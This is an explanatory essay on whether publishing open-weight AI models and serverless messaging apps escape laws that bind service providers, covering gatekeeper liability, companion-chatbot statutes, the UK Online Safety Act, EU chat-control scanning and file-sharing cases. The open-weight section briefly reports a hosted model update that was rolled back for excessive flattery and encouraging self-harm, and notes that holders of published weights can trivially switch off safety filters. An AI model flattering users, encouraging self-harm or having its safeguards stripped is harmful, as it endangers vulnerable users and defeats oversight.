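# Can peer-to-peer distribution of open-weight AI models defeat laws that bind AI service providers? A comparison with serverless messaging

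## How laws bind a service provider, and what changes when there is none

An AI language model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model responds. Most people never handle this file. They type into an app, and a company runs the model on its own servers and sends back the answer. Most laws on AI services assume this arrangement and place their duties on the company, which must check who its customers are, watch for misuse, or pay when the service injures someone.

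Some developers, however, publish their weights. Anyone can then copy the file, pass it on and run the model at home. Messaging offers a rough precedent, since several apps carry messages without a central server and may have no company behind them that a law could bind as "the provider". Whether AI law faces the same difficulty depends on what each duty requires, whom it binds, and why legislators chose to regulate companies.

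### Why legislators bind intermediaries

A state that wants to keep prescription drugs from people who abuse them relies on doctors rather than policing every patient, because doctors are far fewer, easy to identify, and able to stop the abuse by not signing the prescription. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, named this strategy gatekeeper liability, in which the law penalises a private party who neither commits the wrong nor chiefly profits from it, but who could prevent it by refusing to cooperate. Holding accountants liable for their clients' frauds is a standard case.

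Copyright worked this way for most of its history. The legal scholar Tim Wu, who drew the doctor comparison, found in *When Code Isn't Law* (2003) that copyright owners pursued publishers, record manufacturers and film studios, and that before 1990 there were hardly any cases against people for copying at home. The internet made gatekeepers even more attractive targets, because it let individuals do harm at a distance, and those individuals were hard to find and often too poor to be worth suing. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes how American courts and legislators turned to the businesses that carry, host or index other people's material.

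Zittrain quotes Kraakman's four conditions for holding an intermediary liable for others' misconduct. First, penalties on the wrongdoers must fail to deter serious misconduct. Second, the intermediary must not already have enough reason to step in. Third, it must be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoers want or what alternatives the market offers them. Fourth, it must be able to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

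Open weights make the condition about market alternatives especially hard to meet. A company may fully control its own chatbot and still prevent very little if the people it turns away can run a comparable model on a desktop computer. Its remaining customers still bear the burden of the checks. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that, for corporate fraud, gatekeeper liability is worth adding to the liability of wrongdoers and their firms only where it deters at a lower cost than the alternatives would. A gatekeeper that determined users can bypass may fail that test even though it does everything the law requires.

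Wu's own subject was software that people write in order to walk around the gatekeeper. He compares the programmer to a tax lawyer, who leaves the law as it stands and reshapes behaviour to fit its gaps. People will pay for a way around a law, on his account, when

*expected benefit > (expected punishment − the reduction the device buys) + price of the device.*

Wu imagines a driver who gains $50 by speeding. The fine is $500 and the chance of getting caught is one in five, so the expected punishment is $100 and the driver obeys. A $40 radar detector that never fails cuts the expected punishment to zero. The driver now comes out $10 ahead by buying the detector and speeding, even though the speed limit and the fine haven't changed.

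Running an AI model locally, without a provider, requires a good enough computer and some skill, and the user gives up the best hosted model. That is worthwhile for someone whom every hosted service would refuse, but not for someone who wants help with a cover letter. The loss in quality may not be large. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a review of how local models affect AI governance, estimates that by mid-2025 models that run on personal machines were only a few months behind the leading proprietary ones.

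Wu doubted that the method would work much beyond music, because copyright had two unusual weaknesses. It depended almost entirely on gatekeepers, and the public did not much believe in it. Wu cites a 2000 Pew survey in which 78 percent of people who downloaded music did not regard doing so as stealing. Duties on AI services also depend on gatekeepers. Public support for these duties probably varies widely, since many adults who resent age checks would be appalled by a model built for fraud.

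### The parts of a duty

Most of the duties at issue are provider-based, meaning that only someone who controls a service can perform them. Each has an addressee (the person it binds), something the addressee controls, an act the addressee must perform, and a sanction for not performing it.

Companion chatbots, which are built to sustain a human-like relationship with the user, are a good worked example because American states have legislated heavily on them. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states with such laws, with three in force and the rest due to take effect in 2027. The laws commonly require crisis protocols and safeguards for minors.

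California's SB 243 applies to the "operator", which the enacted text (LegiScan, *CA SB243*) defines as whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to people in California. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, the statute reaches anyone who puts a covered chatbot in front of users, whether or not they built the model. It imposes safety duties towards users who express suicidal thoughts, requires annual reports from July 2027, and lets private individuals sue. Under a second Californian statute, signed in September 2026, operators must also either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a minor, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026).

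New York followed in October with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that providers must verify age by more than one method, at least one of which does not rely on government identification, and must then delete the age data. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the penalties as $25,000 and notes that a company can avoid the checks by removing the restricted features for everyone.

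For a company that runs such a chatbot in both states, the duties to identify customers, to monitor use and to answer for harm come apart like this:

| | Identify customers (New York) | Monitor use (California) | Answer for harm (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The chatbot's provider | The operator | The operator |
| What it controls | Who can open an account and reach which features | The servers through which every message passes | The design of the service, and its own money |
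| Act required | Verify age before offering restricted features | Protect users who express suicidal thoughts; report yearly | Compensate a user who sues and wins |
| Sanction | A financial penalty | A private lawsuit | A judgment against the company's assets |

An age check is a limited know-your-customer duty, because a chatbot company has to learn only a user's age, while a bank has to learn a customer's name. In Kraakman's terms, as Zittrain sets them out, a company that checks ages is a "bouncer", which turns people away by a simple rule. Monitoring users makes the company a "chaperone", a more demanding role because it has to follow what the client does over time. For example, a company cannot respond to a suicidal message unless its software reads users' messages.

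Checking and watching require control of the service at the moment of use. Answering for harm requires money to pay damages and a legal connection to the injury. A developer, a shopkeeper or an employer may have both without running a service, so there is reason to expect liability to outlast the other two duties when the service disappears.

Whether a law applies also depends on how it defines the party it binds. The UK's Online Safety Act applies to whoever controls who can use a service, so where no such service exists, it may apply to nobody. The EU AI Act, by contrast, counts anyone who develops an AI model and places it on the market as a provider, which includes a developer who publishes weights and never runs a server.

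### What changes when users hold the weights

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, regardless of its licence or whether the developer has disclosed the training data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use two OpenAI releases to illustrate the control a developer gives up by publishing weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the weights and copies already on users' machines would keep working. People were downloading that model from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

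The developer's rules lose force in the same way. A company that runs a model can close the account of someone who breaks its usage policy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls that policy "a document, not a control" once the weights are public. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the model can also trivially switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers.

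Running the model on hardware that the user controls, or local running, removes the company from the conversation, so no outsider sees the prompts or answers. A bank or hospital may want this for confidential records, and it is lawful for most purposes. Local running turns the model from a service into a product. CERT.at's *Chat Control vs. File Sharing* (2025) applies this distinction to messaging and gives an example from the 1980s, when FedEx tried to sell faxing as a service, but customers bought their own fax machines and the service collapsed.

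Peer-to-peer distribution is a separate matter that concerns how the file reaches the user. Wu compares it to a study group, where each student brings and takes material and no single absence stops the exchange, unlike a lecture, where one teacher supplies everybody. Users' computers pass pieces of the file to one another, with no central host. Wu found that purely peer-to-peer networks are rare because somebody usually has to supply the software, help newcomers find their first peer, or keep an index of what is available, and anyone who does so is a possible defendant. Napster, the music-sharing service that record companies sued in 1999, was brought down because it kept the index on its own computers, even though the songs were on its users' computers.

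These two changes have different legal effects, because peer-to-peer distribution removes the host of the file, while running the model locally removes the operator of the service. A person who downloads a model from Hugging Face and runs it at home has a host but no operator. A start-up that gets the same model from a peer-to-peer network and offers it to the public as a companion chatbot is an operator, and California's duties apply to it in full. Running a model locally therefore matters much more for age checks and conversation monitoring than how the file was distributed.

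The comparison with messaging is also loose because a serverless messaging app needs other people's devices, or relays that others run, every time someone sends a message, while a model needs the network only once. *AI Goes Off the Grid* observes that a single download, or a copy carried in on a disk, is enough to put a model beyond a national firewall. But a model is more exposed to the law while it is being developed. A couple of volunteers can write a messaging app, whereas training a large model still takes a data centre and a great deal of money, so there is generally an identifiable organisation behind it.

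### Three outcomes that "evade" confuses

People say that a technology evades a law when they may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

**The law binds nobody** when no one fills the role the statute describes. Suppose a woman in Sacramento downloads an open-weight model and sets it up on her laptop as a companion. It is hard to say who makes a platform available to her. A court might decide that the publisher of the program she used to run the model does. If it does not, SB 243 applies to no one in this case, and nobody has broken it. Wu uses the legal philosopher Leo Katz's word "avoision" for the deliberate use of such gaps, meaning conduct that defeats a law's purpose while staying outside its terms. Only a legislature, or a court willing to read the definition broadly, can close the gap, so more policing would not help.

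**The law binds somebody who cannot be reached.** A developer may owe a duty but be anonymous, have no assets, or be in a country that ignores foreign judgments, so the duty goes unperformed. This is closer to what Wu calls evasion, which lowers the odds of punishment for an act that remains unlawful. File-sharers were largely in this position. Copyright law applied to people who shared songs without permission, but there were too many of them to sue. Investigators, money and cooperation between states can make such people easier to reach without new legislation.

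**The duty moves to someone else.** The software developer Dries Buytaert, in *Responsibility follows control* (2026), observes that open weights "unbundle control": the model's developer decides on training and release, a repository decides which files to carry, a product builder decides what the system can touch, and the user decides what to ask of it. He wants legislators to place an obligation at each of these points. Some liability can shift even without new legislation. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns that a business running an open-weight model itself may have no provider to indemnify it for harmful output, and so may bear a loss that the supplier of a hosted service would have shared. Courts could also shift liability back to developers. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) argues that giving code away for the public good does not excuse developers from taking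 due care.

Zittrain predicted that as central services disappeared across the internet, those with interests to protect would press software developers to build in ways of recalling or altering programs after users had obtained them.

When a legal duty shifts to a new party, it seldom shifts in full, because that party controls less than the previous one did. Hugging Face once took down a model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan, but *AI Goes Off the Grid* records that copies remained available elsewhere. A host that removes a file still cannot read what people type into the copies they already have. A developer's internal controls also do not apply to those who later modify or redeploy its model, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this gap as a reason to require similar controls downstream.

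The same download can produce all three outcomes at once, a different one for each duty, so "AI regulation" has to be tested one duty at a time. Once the weights are public and the model runs on the user's own machine, does the law still impose the duty on anyone? If it does, does that person control enough to perform it? If they do not perform it, can a court or regulator reach them? If the answer to the first question is no, the law binds nobody. If the answer to the second is no, the person bound cannot perform the duty, and it will lapse unless legislators or judges assign it to someone with more control. How much of the original protection survives then depends on what the new person can do. If the answer to the third is no, the law binds someone who is out of reach.

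## Messaging without a server: which duties lose their addressee, and how states respond

Serverless messaging apps often still use a server, such as a relay or mail server run by someone other than the app's makers. But no single company carries everyone's messages, so it is harder for a state to find a provider to bind.

How much harder this becomes depends on the app's design. Suppose Maya is at a music festival outside Leeds and messages her brother Sam, who is across the field, asking him to meet her at the gate. She could use any of four apps, and a court or regulator would have different people to approach for each.

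### One message by four routes

When Maya messages Sam on Signal, her phone encrypts the message and sends it to Signal's servers, which hold it until Sam's phone collects it. The encryption is end-to-end, meaning that only the two phones have the keys. Schwieter (2025) explains in *Online Safety Regulation & Private Online Communications* that Signal cannot read the message unless Maya or Sam reports it. Signal still decides who may open an account, and it asks for a phone number first. A state could order it to close Maya's account, refuse new users from a particular country, or change the app. A court could also demand its records, but when an American grand jury subpoenaed them in 2016, Signal had little to give beyond the time a user registered and the date of their last connection. Signal also depends on the companies that rent it cloud servers and on phone companies to deliver the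 codes that confirm new users' numbers.

Delta Chat looks like any other messenger but sends its messages as email. When Maya writes to Sam, her phone encrypts the text and passes it to her mail server, which passes it to Sam's server, where his phone fetches it. The message never goes through Merlinux, the German company behind the app. The two mail operators can't read it, but each can see which addresses are writing to each other and when, and each can close a mailbox. A court that wanted to know Maya's contacts could serve her mail operator with the same order it would use for anyone's email. Some duties therefore still have an addressee, and Maya chooses who it is when she picks a mail operator, which could be a large mail company, her employer, or a friend with a spare computer.

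Briar delivers messages without a mail server. After Maya and Sam exchange codes, their phones connect over Tor, a network that passes traffic through several volunteer-run relays so that no single relay can identify both ends of the connection. Maya's message stays on her phone until Sam's comes online. She has no account for anyone to close. A Tor relay's operator cannot tell her messages from other traffic, so it could obey an order to stop carrying them only by blocking everyone's traffic. A state can still order internet companies to block Tor, with mixed success, and its police can seize a phone.

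Bitchat, which Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey announced in July 2025, can also work without the internet. According to Apple World Today, its Bluetooth mesh needs no mobile service, user accounts or central servers. Maya's phone passes the message to a stranger's phone nearby, which passes it to another, until it reaches Sam. Each hop covers a short distance and needs another person with the app, so the mesh suits a festival but may not work at all in a village. The strangers who carry the message don't know they are carrying it, and ordering them to stop would be pointless. Bitchat can also use volunteer-run relays on the internet to reach people further away, and a state could identify the operators of those relays.

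Encryption and the absence of a server prevent compliance with different duties, though people often confuse their effects. Encryption alone prevents a provider from reading messages in transit, so Signal cannot comply with a duty to do so even though it runs servers. Removing the server also rules out measures that encryption still allows, such as checking a user's age at registration, closing an account or keeping a record of who wrote to whom.

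Client-side scanning is a kind of monitoring that needs no server, because the app checks a picture or text on the user's own phone before encrypting it. Briar's developers could build a scanner into their app about as easily as Signal's could. A law could make them do so only if it binds them, and users might still avoid the scanner by getting a version of the app without it.

### Who controls "who can use" a service

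Britain's Online Safety Act places its duties on service providers. A provider must assess the risk that people will use its service for illegal content and take steps to reduce that risk. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require a provider to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages.

Section 226 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines who the provider is. For a "user-to-user service", on which people encounter what other users post or send, it is the entity that has "control over who can use" that part of the service. If no entity has that control but one or more individuals do, those individuals are the provider. The section contains no further fallback for a service over which nobody has such control. Applied to the four apps, the test comes out roughly like this:

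| App | Who controls who can use it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The organisation that issues and closes accounts | It is the provider |
| Delta Chat | Each mail operator, for its own mailboxes | The operator fits the test, but the Act exempts services that carry only email |
| Briar | Nobody, apart from users choosing their own contacts | Probably no provider |
| Bitchat over Bluetooth | Nobody | Probably no provider, and perhaps no "internet service" for the Act to regulate |

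The Act's first schedule exempts email, and a Delta Chat message is an email, although the drafters presumably had ordinary mail in mind rather than a chat app built on top of it. Bitchat may fall outside the Act for a different reason. The Act covers services available by means of the internet, and phones that pass a message along by Bluetooth aren't using the internet. That reason doesn't apply when Bitchat sends the same message through an internet relay.

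Maya decides whether Sam may contact her on Briar, so one could argue that Briar's users jointly control who can use it and are therefore all its providers. Maya would then have to assess the risk of illegal content on a network she can't observe. A court would try hard to avoid that conclusion. The argument is more plausible for someone who sets up a large private group, because that person admits each member.

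A regulator would more plausibly target the developers, because they write the code. They could add a registration step or an age check to the next release, or make the app refuse to start in a given country. Section 226 doesn't define control, and a court keen to give effect to the Act might hold that developers have control if they can shut people out, even if they never do. That reading is persuasive where an app's code is secret, updates install themselves and old versions stop working, because the developer could quickly exclude a whole class of users.

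It is weaker for Briar and Bitchat, whose source code is public. Users can decline an update, and another programmer can publish a version without the new check. The developers control their own edition of the app, but this gives them only limited control over who can use the network.

Subsection 12 also counts against the regulator. It says that a person who provides an "access facility", such as an app store or internet access service, does not count as having control over who can use the service. Apple can keep an app from nearly every iPhone owner in a country, yet Parliament chose not to make Apple the provider. A developer who can only withdraw the app from its own download page is in much the same position. A fully serverless app with public code probably has no provider under section 226, though only a court can settle the question.

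Ofcom can ask a court to make app stores and internet companies restrict access to a service, but only when the service's provider has breached its duties. If Briar has no provider, nobody has breached those duties, and Ofcom appears to have no ground for an order against an app store either. Parliament could close this gap by amending the definition or by giving Ofcom a power over app stores that does not depend on a provider's breach.

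### The same duty in Britain and in Delaware

Matrix falls between Signal and Briar. It is a federated chat standard, which means that people with accounts on different, independently run servers can talk to each other, much as with email. Every Matrix server has an operator who decides who gets an account, so each operator meets the test in section 226. When one service is split into hundreds, the law applies to hundreds of providers, many of them volunteers.

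Two of those operators disagree about who must comply with age verification laws. The Matrix.org Foundation, which is based in the UK and runs a public server, has accepted that public Matrix servers must uphold these laws, "as misguided as they might be". Unredacted's *The UK Online Safety Act & age verification* quotes that statement and disagrees with it. Unredacted is an American non-profit, incorporated in Delaware, which runs a Matrix server and other tools for private communication. It agrees that the Act binds the Foundation but denies that the Act applies to Unredacted itself, and it will not check ages or collect identity documents.

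Unredacted's case is mostly about enforcement. It argues that the SPEECH Act, a US statute, bars US courts from enforcing foreign judgments that restrict speech more than the First Amendment allows. It adds that state laws exclude foreign regulatory fines from enforcement, and that the legal assistance treaty between the two countries covers only criminal matters. It also cites an August 2025 warning from the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to American technology companies that censoring Americans at a foreign power's request could violate US law.

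The rule against enforcing foreign fines is probably a stronger argument than the SPEECH Act, which deals with defamation and similar claims and so is an awkward fit for a regulator's fine. None of these arguments shows that the British Act doesn't apply. By its own terms, it covers foreign services that have a significant number of British users or target the British market. Depending on who uses its server, Unredacted may well owe the duty and still be safe from any penalty for ignoring it.

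Ofcom has already had this problem with a much larger target. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information, and 4chan refused to pay. By then, 4chan and another site, Kiwi Farms, had sued Ofcom in an American federal court.

A fifteen-year-old in Leeds may have to prove her age to one Matrix server but not to another, though she can join many of the same conversations from either. Unredacted openly recommends that newcomers register on a server outside Britain. An agreement between the British and American governments could in principle make Unredacted's position untenable. It would not affect Briar, which has no operator that a cooperative American court could act against.

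### The European Union's scanning rules

Much of the European debate about messaging concerns "chat control", the popular name for a regulation against child sexual abuse material that the European Commission proposed in May 2022. The proposal would have obliged providers to detect such material, with orders that could extend to end-to-end encrypted services (Pingen 2025, *CSAM Regulation*). This full monitoring duty has not become law, but the prospect of it might lead people to want an app with no provider to receive the order.

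The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), now in force, permits but does not require providers to look for child sexual abuse in messages. It temporarily lifts part of the confidentiality protection in EU privacy rules. Providers may compare pictures with a database of known abuse images, or use software to look for signs that an adult is grooming a child. A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the provider reports it. Providers must publish yearly reports that include their error rates, and may store what they find for at most twelve months. The regulation excludes audio and any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied".

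*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) identifies the measure as Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which expires on 3 April 2028. The regulation replaced an earlier version that lapsed on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against an extension. For more than three months, the companies had no legal cover for scanning, but some continued anyway, according to Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*. The journalist Markus Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, names the companies that scan voluntarily as Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo.

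The EU rules give a Signal user in Lisbon no reason to switch to Briar, because the interim regulation already excludes Signal's encrypted messages. Someone who leaves ordinary webmail avoids possible scanning, but Signal works as well as Briar for that purpose.

If the interim regulation did impose a duty, it would also be difficult to identify a provider behind Briar. The regulation covers "interpersonal communications services", a term from the EU's telecommunications code, which defines them as services "normally provided for remuneration". Advertising can count as remuneration, so a free app is not automatically excluded. But the definition would be hard to apply to volunteers who publish a program, show no advertising and carry no messages.

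The permanent regulation could change this, but it is still being negotiated. The Commission, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have been in three-way talks, known as trilogues, since December 2025. Meister reported from leaked papers that by June they had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out. They disagreed most about whether companies should be required or merely allowed to search their users' content, and how many users a search should cover. The Commission had proposed searches of all users' content. The Parliament wanted compulsory searches of suspects only. The governments wanted to give companies a lasting right to scan without requiring them to do so.

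The Parliament and the Council made little progress towards agreement in the autumn. According to a Council note on the trilogue of 29 September, summarised in *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), the Council presidency had no mandate to accept the Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some governments objected to orders against named users, and others to orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that in November the Parliament's negotiators were still insisting on a judge's approval and a search limited to known material. Ireland, which held the presidency, was considering whether to bypass the negotiators and take the matter to the leaders of the political groups.

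The encryption exclusion then came into doubt. According to Reuter, a paper leaked on 1 December showed that the Irish presidency had proposed dropping the explicit protection for end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could let companies introduce client-side scanning. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) is a campaigner's notice published the day before the member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to vote on a negotiating mandate. Breyer expected them to approve it and highlighted an open letter against the plan from nearly 600 scientists. The next trilogue is due on 8 December, and Reuter thought it far from certain that the talks would finish then. Without a deal, the interim regulation continues to April 2028.

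In the EU, a serverless messenger is partly a precaution against scanning duties that legislators have debated for four years but not enacted. It also keeps a company from holding a record of who talks to whom.

India and China already impose such duties. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* describes an Indian rule that requires large messaging companies to be able to identify who first sent a message, without disclosing its content, when a court or authorised official orders it for a serious offence. China requires telecoms operators and internet service providers to give the authorities technical interfaces and help with decryption. Both rules depend on there being a company that has information or technical access to provide.

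### What Russia, China and India did

Russia began by writing to the developers of Delta Chat. In a letter they received on 27 April 2020, Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator, asked them to give it access to user data and to join a state register of providers. They publicly refused, citing the app's design. They had no servers and no access to user data, and they did not know which email provider any user had chosen.

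Roskomnadzor approached Delta Chat again on 11 June 2024, wanting it to register as an "information distribution organizer", the news site CyberInsider reports. Services with that status must store user data, give the Federal Security Service access to it on request and supply encryption keys. Holger Krekel, who manages Merlinux, replied that the company had no central register of addresses, messages or keys. Under the Russian rules, a service that refuses can be blocked.

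Krekel's answer is convincing about the data, because nobody can hand over a key that exists only on a customer's phone. But it doesn't cover every possible demand. Merlinux could have put its name on the register, and it could write a future version of the app that collects more. It can refuse such demands chiefly because it is a German company and Russia has little hold over it, not because compliance is impossible.

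The company also published instructions for setting up small mail servers called chatmail instances, which people with modest technical skills can run. More servers make the network harder to block, but they also create more operators, and a volunteer in Kazan who runs a server for her friends is much easier for Russia to prosecute than a firm in Germany.

China went through Apple's App Store instead. By early April 2026, Apple had removed Bitchat from the Chinese store at the request of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Mendes reports in *Apple pulls Jack Dorsey's messaging app from the Chinese App Store* that Apple told Dorsey the regulator alleged a breach of rules under which apps that can influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment before they launch or update.

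The episode shows that a missing server matters little when a state controls another route to the user. Bitchat had no accounts or messages for anyone to inspect, but the Chinese authorities needed only a company that does business in China and decides which apps its customers can install. Apple is such a company, and iPhone owners in China have few practical ways to install apps from outside its App Store.

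India went further in May 2023, when a single government order blocked fourteen messaging apps, among them Briar, the Swiss messenger Threema and Element, a widely used app for Matrix. Officials said that militants in Jammu and Kashmir were using such apps, and complained that the developers had no representatives in India. The government relied on its power under the Information Technology Act to direct intermediaries to block public access. The apps included centrally run, federated and serverless designs, so the order could not affect them all in the same way. An internet company can block the address of a central server, but Briar has no central server. Blocking Briar's website and store page keeps new users out, but existing users stay connected for as long as Tor works.

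It is unclear whether either measure stopped people using the apps, because there appear to be no public figures for use before and after. This is partly because even the developers cannot count active users of an app with no accounts and no server, and a store's download figures include people who soon deleted the app. Removing an app from a store leaves existing copies on phones but cuts off most new users and most updates. Over time, that may seriously damage a mesh that depends on strangers nearby having the app.

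Russia's attempt to block Telegram, a centrally run messenger, shows that blocking does not always work. The ban lasted from April 2018 to June 2020, and millions of Russians kept using the app throughout. Telegram had the money and engineers to keep moving its traffic to new addresses. A volunteer project has neither, but if it is serverless, it also has fewer addresses to keep reachable.

### How many people have switched

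CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team, predicted in February 2025 that heavy regulation of messaging companies might drive people towards serverless designs. If the EU forced the companies to give police access, messaging might change from a service into a program that people download, with no operator for the police to ask. CERT.at doubted that European states could then lawfully ban the programs or their use, because texting a friend is plainly legal, whereas sending copyrighted files to strangers was legally questionable. It recommended that governments instead seek the companies' cooperation in policing their users.

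In one version of this prediction, a messaging company could reduce its service to a login system and a directory and let its customers' devices carry the messages, much as the original Skype relied on its users' computers. The company would bring its existing users along, which no volunteer project can do. The British Act would still bind it, because whoever runs the login controls who can use the service and is therefore the provider under section 226. However, the company would have fewer messages within its reach.

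Users have not left the large messaging services in large numbers so far. CyberInsider reported that Delta Chat had over 100,000 downloads on Google Play in 2024, when the same store listed more than 100 million for Signal. Both figures are lower bounds and exclude downloads from other sources, but these limitations can't explain a gap of about a thousandfold. Signal is also small compared with WhatsApp, which had more than three billion monthly users in 2025.

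Mendes reports that Bitchat downloads spiked in Uganda, Iran and Nepal during protests and government restrictions on major platforms. Those users had a pressing reason to switch, because their usual apps had stopped working. Their behaviour is weak evidence of what Europeans would do if WhatsApp began scanning their messages. Scanning would alarm some people, but it would not prevent anyone from sending a message.

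The usual obstacle to switching messengers is that a new one is useless to people until their contacts install it too. Someone who downloads an AI model does not face this obstacle. CERT.at concedes that the obstacle slows any move to a new network, but points out that whole populations have left one social network for another before, slowly at first and then very fast. It expects a European law that forces messaging companies to open encrypted conversations to set off such a move. No such law exists, so the low adoption figures are weak evidence against CERT.at's prediction. They do show that the availability of serverless apps has not been enough to draw most people away from companies that the law can bind.

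## Whether authors of software can be liable when nobody runs the service

When a state can't find a provider behind an app, it may take legal action against the people who wrote it. American courts have heard such cases in file sharing and cryptocurrency, and several defendants lost even though they had designed their software to work without them.

Most of these cases concern secondary liability, which is liability for helping or encouraging someone else's unlawful act. If the user broke no law, there is no unlawful act for the author to have helped with.

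### Napster, Grokster and Winny

American copyright law has two kinds of secondary liability. A company is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringement and a direct financial interest in it, even if the company doesn't know about the infringement. Contributory liability depends on what the company knew or intended. For half a century, appeals courts asked whether the company knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) traces this test to a 1971 ruling.

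The Supreme Court gave toolmakers some protection in 1984, after film studios sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder. It held by five votes to four that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful use, such as recording a programme to watch later. Once customers had taken a recorder home, Sony had no further dealings with them and no way of knowing what they taped.

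Napster did have further dealings with its users, because they found one another's songs through the index on its computers. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2001 that the record companies would probably succeed on both kinds of liability, because Napster could search the index for infringing songs and bar the people sharing them. It also had a financial interest, since its future revenue depended on attracting more users, and more music drew them. Napster shut down because it could not comply with the resulting injunction.

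Grokster and StreamCast then offered Napster's former users software without a central index. Grokster's program kept the index on some of its users' computers, while StreamCast's passed each search from one computer to the next. Neither company could control what people did with its program afterwards, and the Ninth Circuit thought the Betamax ruling protected them both.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in 2005. It held that a company is liable for its users' infringements if it supplied its product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". Ochoa recounts that the justices relied on three kinds of evidence: the companies had courted Napster's former users, had made no attempt to filter out infringing files, and sold advertising that earned more as use of the software grew. The Court added that neither the lack of a filter nor knowledge that users were infringing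 would have been enough by itself. A company that gave much the same program to universities for sharing lecture recordings might well have won.

Isamu Kaneko, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, resembled a lone volunteer more than either of these defendants did. In 2002 he released Winny, a free file-sharing program with no central server. Police arrested him in 2004, and a Kyoto court fined him 1.5 million yen for assisting two users who had shared copyrighted works. A higher court acquitted him in 2009, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2011, more than seven years after his arrest. Kaneko had warned users not to share infringing files, and the judges were not satisfied that he had foreseen and accepted infringement on the scale that followed.

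### What *Cox* leaves of liability for a neutral tool

The US Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability much further on 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. In 2013 and 2014 Cox, an internet provider, received more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing songs over BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer system whose users upload while they download. Ochoa notes that Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for repeat infringement in those years, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

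All nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement through specific acts of encouragement, or that the service is tailored to infringement, which means it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Internet access has lawful uses, and Cox had sent its customers warnings.

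Justices Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result but objected to limiting liability to those two routes. They would have kept the older doctrine of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer that a defendant intended what it was practically certain would happen. Law professors Cotropia and Gibson (2026) complain in *Getting Online Copyright Right* that the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'".

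Someone who supplies a neutral tool now faces very little contributory liability. Ochoa criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service, because Sony had no continuing contact with its customers, while Cox went on supplying people it had received notices about. That difference helps software authors, because if Cox could keep serving those customers without being liable, a programmer who publishes a file and never hears from its users again should be safer still.

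*Cox* did not change the rules on vicarious liability, so copyright owners will probably rely more on that doctrine. It requires an ability to supervise, which an author gives up by releasing software that works on its own. *Cox* also does not protect people who infringe directly, and direct infringement requires no intent. A maker of adult films has sued Meta for allegedly using BitTorrent to collect videos for AI training. In the *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (June 2026), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Meta did not dispute that uploading and downloading were both infringing acts.

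Early rulings also suggest that a court may examine one component of a tool separately. NVIDIA distributes a general toolkit for building AI models, and a group of writers allege that it included scripts written to download a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA compared the toolkit to Cox's internet service. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), the judge let the claim proceed in May because the scripts themselves plausibly had no lawful use. Another judge let a photographer's claim go forward against Twitter, now X, which had allegedly ignored more than 100 takedown notices. The judges had to assume that the allegations were true, so these early rulings don't settle who will win.

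### What happened when file-sharing services closed

Winning a lawsuit against a software company does not remove its program from people's computers. The company behind LimeWire, the most popular file-sharing program in the United States, lost on the same ground as Grokster, and in October 2010 a judge ordered it to disable the program. The research firm NPD surveyed American internet users and found that, among those who downloaded music from peer-to-peer networks, the share using LimeWire fell from 56 percent in the third quarter of 2010 to 32 percent in the fourth. The share using FrostWire, which other programmers had built from LimeWire's open code, rose from 10 to 21 percent over the same period.

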